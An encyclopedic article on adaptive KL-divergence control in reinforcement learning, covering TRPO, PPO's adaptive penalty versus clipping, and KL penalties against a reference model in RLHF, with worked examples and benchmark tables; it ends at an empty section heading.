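# Adaptive KL control from classic reinforcement learning to language model fine-tuning

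## What does it mean to control KL divergence?

Adaptive KL control is a technique for keeping a model close to another model while reinforcement learning changes it. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. To control it, an engineer chooses a target divergence, measures the actual divergence during training, and strengthens or weakens a penalty to keep it near the target. Researchers developed the idea on simulated robots and later applied it to language models, where the penalty became standard in training from human feedback.

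### Policies, rewards and reference models

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring the actions it tries. The model is called the policy, and it assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. The reward is the score for an action or a sequence of actions. Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses a thermostat as the simplest case. The situation is the room's temperature, the action is to switch the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. The thermostat starts by switching at random, and over many rounds the actions that lead to reward become more probable.

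A language model is also a policy. Its situation is the text so far, and its actions are the tokens (words or pieces of words) that it can add next. The reward is hard to define because nobody can write down a formula for how helpful an answer is. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) therefore learns the reward from human judgments. People compare answers to the same prompt, engineers fit a reward model to their choices, and the reward model then scores new answers from the policy. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the same loop but replaces the reward model with a checker. For a mathematics problem, the checker compares the final answer with the known one, and for a programming task, it runs a set of tests. The reward is usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

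Both loops start from a model that already writes fluent text, and optimising that model hard can ruin it. In *Regularization*, a chapter of the same book, Lambert lists the symptoms: repeated text, sudden changes of language, strings of special characters, and reasoning that is easy to follow but reaches absurd answers. Engineers therefore often keep a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model, and measure how far the policy has moved from it.

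### The definition, and why the order matters

For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(x) · ln[ P(x) / Q(x) ]

The KL divergence KL(P‖Q) compares how probable outcomes are under P and under Q. For each outcome, divide its probability under P by its probability under Q and take the logarithm; the divergence is the average of these logarithms over outcomes drawn from P. It is never negative, and it is zero only when P and Q are identical. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

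Suppose a reference model faces a choice between two tokens and gives each a probability of 0.5, and training then moves the policy to 0.9 and 0.1. Averaging over the policy's choices gives

KL(policy, reference) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37 nats

while averaging over the reference model's choices gives

KL(reference, policy) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51 nats.

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, so it is not strictly a distance, although practitioners often call it one. The gap between the two values grows as the policy becomes more certain. When the policy's probabilities are 0.999 and 0.001, KL(policy, reference) is only 0.69, just under its ceiling for this example, whereas KL(reference, policy) is 2.76 and has no ceiling. KL(policy, reference) therefore penalizes a policy lightly for abandoning text that the reference model often wrote,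 but heavily for putting a lot of probability on text that the reference model would almost never write. If the reference probability is exactly zero, the penalty is infinite, and, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, this rules the text out.

The names for the two directions of KL divergence are inconsistent. Lambert calls KL(policy, reference) the reverse KL, while *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of training with random rewards, calls it the forward KL. It is therefore safer to write out the order of the two arguments.

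### One token or a whole response

A language model makes hundreds or thousands of choices per answer. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, the OpenAI experiments that brought KL targets to language models, start from the fact that the probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, each one conditional on the tokens before it. Logarithms turn the product into a sum. The KL divergence of a whole response is therefore the sum of the KL divergences at each token, averaged over the texts that the first of the two models writes:

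KL(response) = E[ KL at token 1 + KL at token 2 + … + KL at the last token ]

*Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) derives this step by step for texts of fixed length, and *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) uses the same breakdown for texts of varying length. Nobody can list every possible response, so in practice researchers estimate the KL divergence from sampled responses and average it over a set of prompts.

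The divergence of a whole response therefore depends heavily on its length. If the policy met the two-token choice above 24 times, at about 0.37 nats each, the response would have a total divergence of about 8.8 nats. Ziegler and colleagues used 24-token continuations in their style experiments, and one experiment aimed for 8 nats per continuation, or a third of a nat per token. Over a 2,000-token chain of reasoning, the same 8 nats would average 0.004 per token, so a KL figure means little unless the reader knows whether it is a total per response or an average per token.

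Some methods use the average for this reason. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026), a training method for language model agents, discards a response if the policy has moved too far since generating it. It measures that movement as a mean over tokens so that one threshold works for responses of any length. However, ten large shifts among several thousand unchanged tokens barely change the mean, and those ten tokens may determine the answer.

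### How fast the policy moves, and how far it ends up

Controlling KL divergence also requires choosing which model to compare the policy with. Two choices are common, and confusing them makes this literature much harder to follow.

Update divergence compares the policy before and after one update, or the policy that gathered the data with the one now in training. Algorithms limit it because data from the old policy can predict how well a new policy would do only when the two are similar. The policies close enough for the prediction to hold make up the trust region. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO; Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) required the average of KL(old, new) over the situations visited to stay below a fixed number at every update. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (PPO; Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) tested the same KL(old, new) as a penalty. After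 each update, the new policy becomes the old one and the divergence is measured from zero again.

Reference divergence compares the current policy with a fixed reference model, so it can grow over the whole run. RLHF uses the other order, KL(new, reference). Ziegler and colleagues had practical reasons for limiting this divergence. Their reward model was trained mostly on text from the starting model, so its scores became less reliable as the policy moved away from that model. They also asked people to judge only the style of the continuations and relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic.

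A limit on update divergence does not limit reference divergence. For example, the two-token policy can move from 0.5 to 0.9 in eleven steps of equal size in log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)]. Each step has an update divergence of at most 0.005 nats, and the eleven divergences add up to about 0.04 nats. The final policy is nonetheless 0.37 nats from the reference, about nine times that sum. This happens because KL behaves like a squared distance when the moves are small, so ten small, equal steps in the same direction produce roughly a hundred times the divergence of one step, while their separate divergences add up to only about ten times that of one step.

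A policy can also change sharply in one update while its divergence from the reference stays the same. Suppose the policy's probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and one bad update swaps them. The reference divergence is 0.37 nats both before and after the update, so monitoring it alone would not reveal the change. The update divergence is 1.76 nats, and data from before the update are close to useless for judging the new policy.

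The order of the arguments in the KL divergence matters much less when comparing the policy before and after an update than when comparing it with the reference. On the first of the eleven small steps, KL(old, new) and KL(new, old) are both 0.005 nats. By the end of the run, the divergence between the policy and the reference is 0.37 nats in one order and 0.51 nats in the other.

Many RLHF systems limit both quantities, which Lambert calls double regularization. How much the update limit contributes depends on the number of gradient steps that the optimiser takes on each batch of data. With one step per batch, the policy has not yet moved away from the one that produced the data, so PPO's built-in limit has no effect and only the reference penalty constrains the policy. The open recipe Tülu 3 took four passes over each batch for its models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and one for its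 405-billion-parameter model. Rane, Tyagi and Manry (2026) point out in *OR Else* that PPO's clipping, which most later systems use instead of an explicit KL term to limit each update, puts no hard bound on cumulative drift even when it takes effect.

The reference model can also change during training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests a method that periodically replaces the reference with a newer version of the policy. Each replacement resets the divergence from the reference to zero, so after a few replacements, a low divergence no longer means that the policy is close to the original model.

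### Penalties, constraints and the price of a nat

A constraint or a penalty can limit either divergence. With a constraint, we maximise expected reward subject to KL ≤ δ. With a penalty, we maximise expected reward − β · KL, so one more nat of divergence improves the objective only if it adds more than β to the expected reward. For any constraint that restricts the policy, some value of the penalty coefficient β gives the same solution, and that value is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier. If the best policy already lies inside the limit, the constraint changes nothing and the multiplier is zero.

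In the two-token case, suppose the first token earns a reward of 1 and the second earns 0. Under a KL limit of 0.37 nats, the best policy gives the first token a probability of 0.9, the highest the limit allows. At that point, additional divergence increases expected reward at a rate of 1/ln 9, or about 0.46 per nat. If a penalty of β = 0.46 per nat replaces the limit, training ends at the same probability. Below 0.9, raising the probability adds more reward than penalty, and above 0.9 it adds more penalty than reward.

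Doubling the reward, so that the first token scores 2, changes the scale of the scores but nothing else about the task. The constrained policy still gives that token a probability of 0.9, and only the implied β changes, from 0.46 to 0.91. With β fixed at 0.46, the probability rises to about 0.99 and the divergence increases from 0.37 to 0.63 nats.

This is why the choice between a penalty and a constraint matters in practice even though the two are equivalent on paper. The theory behind TRPO leads to a penalty, but Schulman and colleagues explain in the PPO paper that TRPO used a constraint because a single β rarely works well across different problems, or even throughout one problem, since conditions change as the policy learns. *TROLL* (2025), a trust-region method for language models, computes the multiplier separately for each token instead of guessing it. Very few tokens exceed the limit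 and need correction, though the paper describes those few as highly relevant. The exact correspondence between a penalty coefficient and a KL limit holds in the idealised problem, where the optimiser can reach any policy, but a neural network trained in noisy steps approximates it at best.

### Three ways to set β

Most people who train with a KL penalty choose a value for β and keep it fixed. In *Lecture 10* of a course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert gives the example of open-instruct, an open training codebase with β fixed at 0.05. The KL divergence is then whatever results from training with that β.

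A trainer can also schedule β in advance. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to turn questions into database queries, used 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40, and zero after that. Compared with a run that had no penalty, the schedule gave 2.09% better accuracy when the model always took its most probable token, and the policy's choices stayed varied for about twice as long. There was no run with a constant β, so the gain may come from having a penalty early on rather than from the schedule. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a schedule that divided β by 2, then 3, and so on in successive rounds clearly beat a constant β, but it did not do as well as replacing the reference model. Both schedules set β by the step count, regardless of how far the policy has moved.

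The remaining option is to adjust β by feedback, using a rule called an adaptive KL controller. The trainer sets a target KL and measures the actual divergence during training. The rule raises β when the measurement is too high and lowers it when it is too low. It works with either kind of divergence: the PPO paper applied it to KL(old, new), and Ziegler and colleagues applied it to KL(new, reference). A recent version appears in *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026), which trains Llama 3.2 models on scientific argumentation with a target KL of 0.03. The rule multiplies β by 1.5 when the measured KL exceeds 0.036, divides it by 1.5 when the KL falls below 0.024, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. It also keeps β between 0.02 and 0.15, a range it can cross in five increases. Once β reaches 0.15, the divergence can keep rising past the target because the rule can't raise β any further.

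## Why did reinforcement learning start limiting each policy update?

A reinforcement learning algorithm chooses its next policy using data from the last one, which cover only the situations that policy reached. A new policy that acts differently also reaches different situations, where there may be little or no data. Limits on how far the new policy can diverge from the last one grew out of attempts to work out how large a change the old data can support.

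### When old data stop predicting

Suppose a robot takes two strides, each either short or long. Two short strides earn 0, one long stride earns 1, and two long strides make the robot fall, which earns −10. The old policy takes each stride long with probability 0.01, so the robot falls once in 10,000 attempts, and nearly every long stride in the data earned a point. We can use those data to predict the average reward of a policy that takes more long strides, if we assume that the robot will encounter each situation as often as it did before. The prediction is that raising the probability of a long stride to 0.3 will lift the average reward from 0.02 to 0.53. The average actually drops to −0.48, because the robot now falls on 9% of attempts. A smaller increase, to 0.05, would have raised the average to 0.07, close to the predicted 0.09. The prediction error is 12 times the square of the change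 in probability, so doubling the change quadruples the error.

Policy updates would need no limit if the robot knew every situation exactly and could choose separately in each. It would take a long stride first and a short one second, and earn 1 every time. But a neural network uses the same parameters in every situation, so training it to take a long stride after a short one can also make it take a long stride after a long one. The old policy also takes a second long stride so rarely that the data contain very few examples of what happens next.

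A policy's return J is its total reward, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. An action's advantage is the extra return it brings over the old policy's average action in the same situation, if the old policy takes over afterwards. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved that J(new) − J(old) equals the discounted sum of the old policy's advantages along the paths that the new policy takes. Data from the old policy can be used to estimate the advantages, but it doesn't show which paths the new policy will take. Algorithms therefore maximise a surrogate, L(new), which weights situations by how often the old policy met them. The surrogate and the true return agree for tiny changes, so the surrogate shows in which direction to change the policy, but not how far.

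### Early limits on the step

The classic method, greedy policy iteration, switches to the action with the highest estimated value in every state, even though those estimates can be wrong. Kakade and Langford note that if the estimates are off by at most e, the return can fall by up to 2γe/(1 − γ), which is 198 times e when γ = 0.99. This is still a problem, and *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) starts from the same observation that approximation errors often mislead greedy updates.

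Their remedy, conservative policy iteration, follows the greedy policy on only a fraction α of actions and the old policy on the rest. If returns are rescaled to lie between 0 and the maximum reward R, then

J(new) − J(old) ≥ [α/(1 − γ)] · [A − 2αR/(1 − γ)]

where A is the greedy policy's average advantage in the situations that the old policy visits. The gain grows with α and the possible loss with α², so a small enough α always helps when A is positive. The bound is highest at α = (1 − γ)A/4R, which guarantees an improvement of at least A²/8R. That is very cautious. With R = 1, A = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the new policy takes one action in 4,000 from the greedy policy, for a guaranteed gain of 0.00125. The mixtures are also awkward to use with neural networks, since each update adds another network to the mixture.

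A year earlier, *A Natural Policy Gradient* (Kakade, 2001) had changed how the size of a step is measured. An ordinary gradient step limits the change in the parameters, but the same parameter change can alter one policy greatly and another very little. The natural gradient instead uses the Fisher information matrix F, which describes how strongly each parameter change alters the action probabilities. For a small parameter change Δ, the average KL(old, new) is about ½ΔᵀFΔ, so limiting this quantity limits the change in behaviour.

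In one test with two states, staying in the first gave a reward of 1 and staying in the second gave 2. With the ordinary gradient, the policy learned fastest in the state it visited most, which was the one with the lower reward. The better state's share of visits fell from 20% to about one in ten million before the policy recovered. The natural gradient reached the best policy about ten million times sooner. In the game Tetris, greedy policy iteration improved quickly and then got much worse, for reasons Kakade could not explain, while the natural gradient improved a little more slowly and did not collapse. With the natural gradient, someone still had to choose the learning rate that set the length of each step.

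Bagnell and Schneider (2003), in *Covariant Policy Search*, derived a similar measure from the probabilities that a policy gives to whole paths. Peters, Mülling and Altün (2010), in *Relative Entropy Policy Search*, built on this and made the KL limit explicit. Their method, REPS, maximises expected reward while keeping the KL divergence between the new policy's distribution of situations and actions and the observed one below a chosen number. When the data come from the old policy, the solution has a simple form:

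new probability ∝ old probability × exp(score/η)

The score estimates how much better an action turned out than expected. If one action scores η higher than another, the update multiplies its odds against the other by e, about 2.7. Here η is the Lagrange multiplier of the KL limit, the counterpart of β. REPS recomputes it from the data at every update.

REPS beat ordinary and natural gradients on three small problems, averaged over 150 runs. It did less well on simulated table tennis, where it had to choose among prepared strokes. Its success rate rose from about 24% but stalled at about 39%, and it reached 59% only with a better starting policy. Peters and colleagues warn that setting the limit too high can destroy the policy, and they leave the choice of value to the user.

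### TRPO's guarantee

Schulman and colleagues extended the bound for conservative policy iteration from mixtures to any pair of policies:

J(new) ≥ L(new) − C · max KL(old, new), with C = 4εγ/(1 − γ)²

The maximum is over all situations, and ε is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any situation. The proof pairs the two policies so that they choose the same action as often as possible, and α is the highest probability, in any situation, that they choose differently. The surrogate correctly accounts for the first time they differ. It can be wrong only when they differ again, as with the robot's second long stride, so the error grows with α². Since α² is never more than the maximum KL, the bound can use the maximum KL instead.

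Call the right-hand side of the bound M(new). Maximising M can never lower the return:

1. If the policy stays the same, the KL is zero and the surrogate equals the true return, so M(old) = J(old).
2. The old policy is one of the candidates, so the policy that maximises M has M(new) ≥ M(old).
3. The theorem guarantees J(new) ≥ M(new).

Together these give J(new) ≥ M(new) ≥ M(old) = J(old). The argument requires exact advantages, but any policy with a higher M will do, even if it doesn't maximize M.

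C is so large that the penalty allows only tiny policy updates. With ε = 1 and γ = 0.99, C is 4 × 0.99/0.01², or 39,600, so the penalty is 39,600 · KL. In each situation, the new policy's average advantage is at most 2α, and the discounted weights of all future steps add up to 100, so the surrogate can rise by at most 200α, which is no more than 200√KL. Once the KL passes about 0.000026 nats, the penalty exceeds any possible gain. A policy that splits its choices evenly between two actions could therefore move from 50% to at most about 50.4% in one update, and would usually move less.

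C also grows without limit as the discount factor γ approaches 1. Language model training commonly uses γ = 1, and *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the theoretical trust region then contains only the old policy.

### From the theorem to an algorithm

TRPO keeps the surrogate and the KL divergence but drops C. It maximises L(new) while keeping the average KL(old, new) at or below δ. It uses the average because limiting the maximum would require one constraint per situation, which is impractical to solve.

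Each update begins by collecting data with the old policy, in one of two ways. The simpler method, single path, runs whole episodes. The other, vine, resets a simulator to some of the situations reached and tries several actions from each. This gives less noisy estimates but requires a simulator that can be reset. To evaluate a new policy on the old data, the surrogate weights each sampled action by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one.

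The algorithm then replaces the surrogate with a linear approximation, gᵀΔ, where g is the gradient, and the KL limit with the quadratic ½ΔᵀFΔ ≤ δ. The solution points in the natural gradient direction, F⁻¹g. TRPO scales the step so that the quadratic equals δ, whereas the natural gradient method multiplies the same direction by a fixed step size. The implied penalty coefficient in TRPO is √(gᵀF⁻¹g/(2δ)), so it is larger when the gradient is steeper.

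For the 33,500-parameter network that Schulman and colleagues used on Atari games, the matrix F would have more than a billion entries. The conjugate gradient method avoids building F because it uses only products of F with a vector, and ten iterations were enough. They computed those products on a tenth of the data, so all the products together took about as much computation as the gradient itself.

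Each update ends with a line search, because the linear and quadratic approximations may be inaccurate over the full step. The search starts with the full step and shrinks it until the actual surrogate objective improves and the actual average KL is within δ. Without this check, the algorithm occasionally took large steps that severely degraded the policy.

### Robots and Atari games

The experiments used δ = 0.01 throughout, nearly 400 times the 0.000026 above. At that limit, the evenly split policy can move from 50% to about 57% in one update.

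Schulman and colleagues trained policies to control the joint torques of three simulated robots, a swimmer, a hopper and a walker. The policies had between 364 and 8,206 parameters and went through 200 updates, each using 50,000 simulated steps for the swimmer and a million for the other two. Both versions of TRPO learned all three gaits and the standard task of balancing a pole on a cart. The natural gradient learned the cart and swimmer tasks but never got the hopper or the walker to move forward, even with the best of several step sizes. The natural gradient differs from single-path TRPO only in using a fixed penalty coefficient instead of a fixed KL limit, so this comparison is the paper's best evidence for the limit itself, although each curve averages only five runs.

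The theoretically correct maximum KL was practical only on the cart problem, where the policy had six parameters. Limiting the maximum KL led to somewhat slower learning than limiting the average KL, but the overall effect was similar. Results on such a small problem provide little evidence about whether the average is a good substitute elsewhere.

On seven Atari games, TRPO learned from screen images with 500 updates, which took about 30 hours on a 16-core computer. At least one version of TRPO beat deep Q-learning, the best-known method at the time, on four games, including Q*bert (7,733 points against 1,952). On Breakout, the better version scored 34 against deep Q-learning's 168. A method that combined tree search with supervised training scored higher than TRPO on every game, though only by a tenth of a point on Pong. Each TRPO result comes from a single run, and scores varied a lot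 from run to run. The argument for TRPO was that the same method could learn both to control robots and to play games.

### What the approximations give up

The proof that the return never falls does not survive the move to δ = 0.01. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, worked out what remains. They proved a bound that uses the average divergence, so that it applies to the limit TRPO actually sets, and found that one update can lower the return by at most

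√(2δ) · γε/(1 − γ)²

where ε is now the largest average advantage, positive or negative, of the new policy in any situation. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the bound allows a fall of 1,400. But no update could cost more than 100 in that case, because the worst possible outcome is an average advantage of −1 at every step. The bound therefore rules out nothing until δ drops below about 0.00005.

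Averaging the KL also allows large changes in rare situations. If the KL is 1 nat in one situation out of a hundred and zero in the rest, the average is 0.01 nats, so a limit of 0.01 allows the update. The bound from Achiam and colleagues covers such cases, but its penalty depends on the square root of the KL, which is much larger than the KL for small steps.

TRPO's theory also leaves out sampling error. It assumes exact advantages, whereas conservative policy iteration gathers enough samples at each update to make an improvement very likely. Queeney, Paschalidis and Cassandras (2021) point out in *Uncertainty-Aware Policy Optimization* that errors from small samples can invalidate the argument for steady improvement, which is why TRPO usually needs so much data per update. Their variant also restricts movement in directions where the gradient estimate is noisy. TRPO's line search doesn't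 solve the problem, because it checks the surrogate and the KL on the sampled data and never measures the new policy's return.

So TRPO's record of steady improvement is an experimental finding, and the theorem explains it only loosely. Kuba, Schroeder de Witt and Foerster (2022) offer another explanation in *Mirror Learning*. They prove, without needing an enormous coefficient, that the return never falls under a much wider class of limits and penalties, which includes those of TRPO and its simpler successor PPO. However, the proof assumes exact values and a policy that can choose separately in each situation. The two-stride robot needed no limit under those conditions, so the result explains little about the errors that come from shared parameters and scarce data.

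### Limiting costs as well as movement

A small step can still lead towards bad behaviour, so Achiam and colleagues added a second kind of limit. Their method, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), maximises the surrogate within TRPO's KL limit while also keeping the expected total of some unwanted quantity, such as time spent in an unsafe area, below a set level. In their tests, simulated robots were rewarded for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower zone, or were rewarded for collecting apples but had to avoid bombs. TRPO, which had only the KL limit, learned policies that broke the safety limits. CPO stayed close to the permitted level throughout training, although its formal guarantee allows a violation of the same form as the fall in return above.

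"Constrained Policy Optimization" (CPO) also tested TRPO with a fixed penalty on the cost. In the circle task with a four-legged robot, a coefficient of 1 was too small to prevent very high costs, while a coefficient of 5 kept costs low but stopped the policy from learning to earn any reward. CPO removed the need to choose a fixed coefficient by computing a new one at every update.

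## How did PPO's adaptive penalty work, and why did clipping replace it?

TRPO kept updates small, but each one needs a second-order calculation. TRPO also does not work with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, or with a network that shares parameters between the policy and its estimates of future reward. In the PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues wanted similar stability from ordinary gradient steps. PPO collects a batch of data, makes several passes over it in small pieces (minibatches), and then collects a new batch with the updated policy. Without a limit on how much the policy changes, those repeated passes can ruin it. The researchers tested a KL penalty, with β either fixed or adaptive, and a simpler limit called clipping.

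### The doubling rule

Because no single β suits every problem, or even the whole of one run, the adaptive version revises it after every update:

1. Maximise the surrogate minus β · KL(old, new), with several passes over the batch.
2. Measure the average KL(old, new) over the batch.
3. Halve β if the measured KL is below target/1.5, double it if the KL is above 1.5 × target, and otherwise leave it alone.

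For a target of 0.01 nats, the rule leaves β unchanged if an update moves the policy by between about 0.0067 and 0.015 nats. Suppose β starts at 1 and the first update moves the policy by 0.04 nats. The rule doubles β to 2. The next update moves the policy by 0.02 nats, still too far, so β doubles again to 4. The third update moves it by 0.012 nats, and β stays at 4. The rule does not undo the two updates that went too far, since each new β applies only to the next update. Schulman and colleagues report that updates rarely missed the target by much, that the starting value of β hardly mattered, and that the algorithm was not very sensitive to the constants 1.5 and 2.

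The rule can also oscillate. If the optimiser fully maximises the penalised objective and the steps are small, KL is proportional to 1/β², so doubling β cuts KL to a quarter. The top of the permitted band is only 2.25 times the bottom, so one doubling can move KL from above the band to below it. At a KL of 0.016, for example, the rule would double β, which would reduce KL to 0.004. It would then halve β, KL would return to 0.016, and the cycle would repeat. PPO stops after a fixed number of passes, often short of the maximum, so KL responds less strongly to changes in β.

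### How clipping works

Clipping does not measure KL at all. For each sampled action, let r be its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and let A be its estimated advantage. The ordinary surrogate averages r · A. The clipped objective averages

min[ r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ]

where "clip" replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range.

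When ε = 0.2 and the old policy chose an action with probability 0.5, the objective improves as the probability rises to 0.6 if the action turned out better than average, or as it falls to 0.4 if the action turned out worse. Beyond those points the objective is flat. The minimum matters when a probability has moved the wrong way. If other samples have lowered a good action's probability to 0.3, the clipped term is flat and provides no gradient to raise it again. The minimum is then r · A, which still has a slope. When Wang, He and colleagues (2019) removed the minimum in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, training failed on all six of their simulated robot tasks.

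A limit on ratios is much stricter for rare actions than a limit on KL. With a ratio limit of 1.2, clipping removes the incentive to raise an action's probability from 0.5 to beyond 0.6, or from 0.01 to beyond 0.012. The first change is a KL of about 0.02 nats, but the second is only 0.0002. A KL limit of 0.02 would let the rarer action's probability rise to about 0.045. Wang and colleagues found that policies trained with KL-based limits kept more varied behaviour than those trained with ratio limits.

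### The original comparison

Schulman and colleagues compared the methods on seven simulated robot tasks, with three random seeds per task and a million steps per run. They rescaled the scores on each task so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Each score below is an average over 21 runs.

| Limit on the update | Setting | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | −0.39 |
| Clipping | ε = 0.1 | 0.76 |
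| Clipping | ε = 0.2 | 0.82 |
| Clipping | ε = 0.3 | 0.70 |
| Adaptive β | target 0.003 | 0.68 |
| Adaptive β | target 0.01 | 0.74 |
| Adaptive β | target 0.03 | 0.71 |
| Fixed β | β = 0.3 | 0.62 |
| Fixed β | β = 1 | 0.71 |
| Fixed β | β = 3 | 0.72 |
| Fixed β | β = 10 | 0.69 |

The score without a limit was negative because one robot, the half-cheetah, performed far worse than a random policy. Some limit was necessary, and clipping at 0.2 scored highest, 0.08 above the best adaptive penalty.

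Adapting β helped very little. The best adaptive setting scored only 0.02 higher than the best fixed setting, which used β = 3 on all seven tasks. The paper gives no error bars, and both settings were the best of several compared on those same tasks. This result gives little support to the claim that no single β works across problems, although seven fairly similar robot tasks are a narrow test of it.

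Schulman and colleagues used clipping in the rest of their experiments, where it beat older methods on almost all the robot tasks. In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) trained more than 250,000 agents and recommended the clipped objective, with ε = 0.25 as a starting point. But their comparison did not include PPO with a KL penalty, so it could not show whether Schulman and colleagues were right to choose clipping over the penalty. Colletti and Holzinger (2026) write in *KLip-PPO* that clipping is now the usual choice in open-source code. Clipping is also part of GRPO, a PPO-like method for language models that scores each answer against others to the same prompt.

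### The adaptive version at scale

The adaptive penalty had one prominent early success. At DeepMind, Heess, TB and colleagues (2017) used it in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* to train simulated walkers, four-legged robots and humanoids on courses with hurdles, gaps and walls. Rewarded mostly for moving forward, they learned to jump, crouch and turn without separate rewards for those skills.

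Many workers collected data in parallel. Each one measured KL on its own data and adjusted a shared coefficient by a smaller factor than a single worker would use. The method also had two added safeguards against large updates. When KL exceeded twice the target, an extra penalty applied, which grew with the square of the excess. This penalty came from code that Schulman had published in 2016. When KL exceeded four times the target, the worker took no more policy steps on that batch.

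On three benchmark tasks, the method performed about as well as TRPO and took less time. Heess and colleagues did not compare it with clipping or with a fixed β, so their results show that an adaptive penalty can work at scale, but not that it worked because of the adaptation.

### Clipping does not bound KL

Clipping removes the incentive to move the policy further, but it does not stop the policy from moving. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues point out in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020) that clipping cannot affect the first gradient step of an update, because every ratio starts at 1. If that step is large, the policy can land far outside the clipping range. Samples outside the range then have zero gradient, so they do nothing to bring the policy back.

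Other samples can push a sample's probability ratio further outside the clipping range, because all samples share the same network. Wang and colleagues checked a million samples and found that the conditions for this held in 25% to 45% of cases, depending on the task. With ε = 0.2, the ratio should stay below 1.2, but the largest ratios exceeded 4 on almost all tasks. On three tasks, more than 30% of ratios ended outside the range.

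Even a perfectly enforced limit on the sampled ratios would not bound KL. Suppose a policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the batch contains only the first action. An update could leave the first action at 0.5, cut the second to one in a million and move the rest of the second's probability to the third. The sampled ratio would be exactly 1, but KL(old, new) would be about 2.9 nats. Wang and colleagues proved that KL has no upper limit in such cases.

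Engstrom and colleagues found that in tuned runs, PPO's mean KL stayed comparable to TRPO's, even though the largest ratios repeatedly exceeded the clipping limit. Wang and colleagues measured the maximum KL across situations instead and found that it grew during training. The two findings are compatible because the mean can stay low while the policy changes a lot in a few situations.

### What was keeping PPO stable?

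Engstrom and colleagues then removed clipping from PPO and retuned the algorithm. It scored 2,867 on Walker2d (against 3,292 for standard PPO), 2,371 on Hopper (against 2,513) and 831 on Humanoid (against 806). Details found mainly in PPO's code, such as rescaling rewards and gradually lowering the learning rate, accounted for more of its advantage over TRPO than the choice of algorithm did. With similar additions, TRPO scored 1,030 on Humanoid, more than PPO.

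Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that performance collapsed on every task when they removed clipping or loosened it by raising ε to 0.6. The learning rate probably explains much of the disagreement. Engstrom and colleagues' tuned runs without clipping used policy learning rates five to seven and a half times smaller than those of standard PPO, while Wang and colleagues list a single, larger rate for all their robot tasks. *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* (2021) supports this explanation, since PPO without clipping kept its mean KL within a trust region on all eight tasks tested when the learning rate was small. Clipping therefore seems to matter most when the steps are large, even though it cannot bound them.

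### Was the penalty really worse?

Later comparisons were less favourable to clipping than the original table. Wang and colleagues ran both versions with ten seeds per task. These are the average rewards over the last 40% of training episodes:

| Task | Clipping | Adaptive β |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 6,620.9 | 3,612.3 |
| Reacher | −6.7 | −6.8 |
| Swimmer | 100.1 | 94.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,600.2 | 4,868.3 |
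| Hopper | 2,848.9 | 3,018.7 |
| Walker2d | 3,276.2 | 3,524.0 |

The adaptive penalty did better on three tasks and slightly worse on two, but it did very badly on Humanoid, the task with the most joints to control. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of finding one adjustment rule that works across tasks. If they are right, adapting β meant having to choose a good rule for changing it instead of a good fixed value.

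Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization*, looked for problems that the usual benchmarks miss. In one test, a policy chose among 100 actions. One action earned a reward of 1, about half of the others earned nothing, and the rest earned about 0.5. Clipped PPO got stuck on the mediocre actions in about half of its runs, because it kept raising the probability of whichever ones it had sampled, which made the best action less and less likely to be sampled. Cutting the learning rate to a hundredth of its original value still left 15% of runs stuck, while training with a penalty on KL(new, old) found the best action in all 20 runs. With 1,000 actions, the penalty succeeded in about 30% of runs and clipping in fewer than 10%.

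In another test, the only useful reward lay in a narrow range of a continuous action. The policy trained with clipping found that range, but a large step then moved it away. A KL penalty reduced this problem because it pulls harder the further the policy moves, so later gradient steps in the same update can bring the policy back. Hsu and colleagues concluded that clipping's advantage was limited to the standard robot benchmarks with Gaussian policies, which draw each action from a bell curve. With a distribution limited to a fixed range, the penalty matched or beat clipping on most of those benchmarks.

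Kuba and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for the adaptive version's weaker results. Their proof of steady improvement covers clipping and a fixed β, but not a rule that suddenly doubles β, because it requires the penalty to change continuously with the policies. However, a method can work without meeting the proof's conditions, and the explanation fits the original table poorly because the adaptive penalty scored slightly higher there than any fixed β.

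### Replies that restore a KL limit

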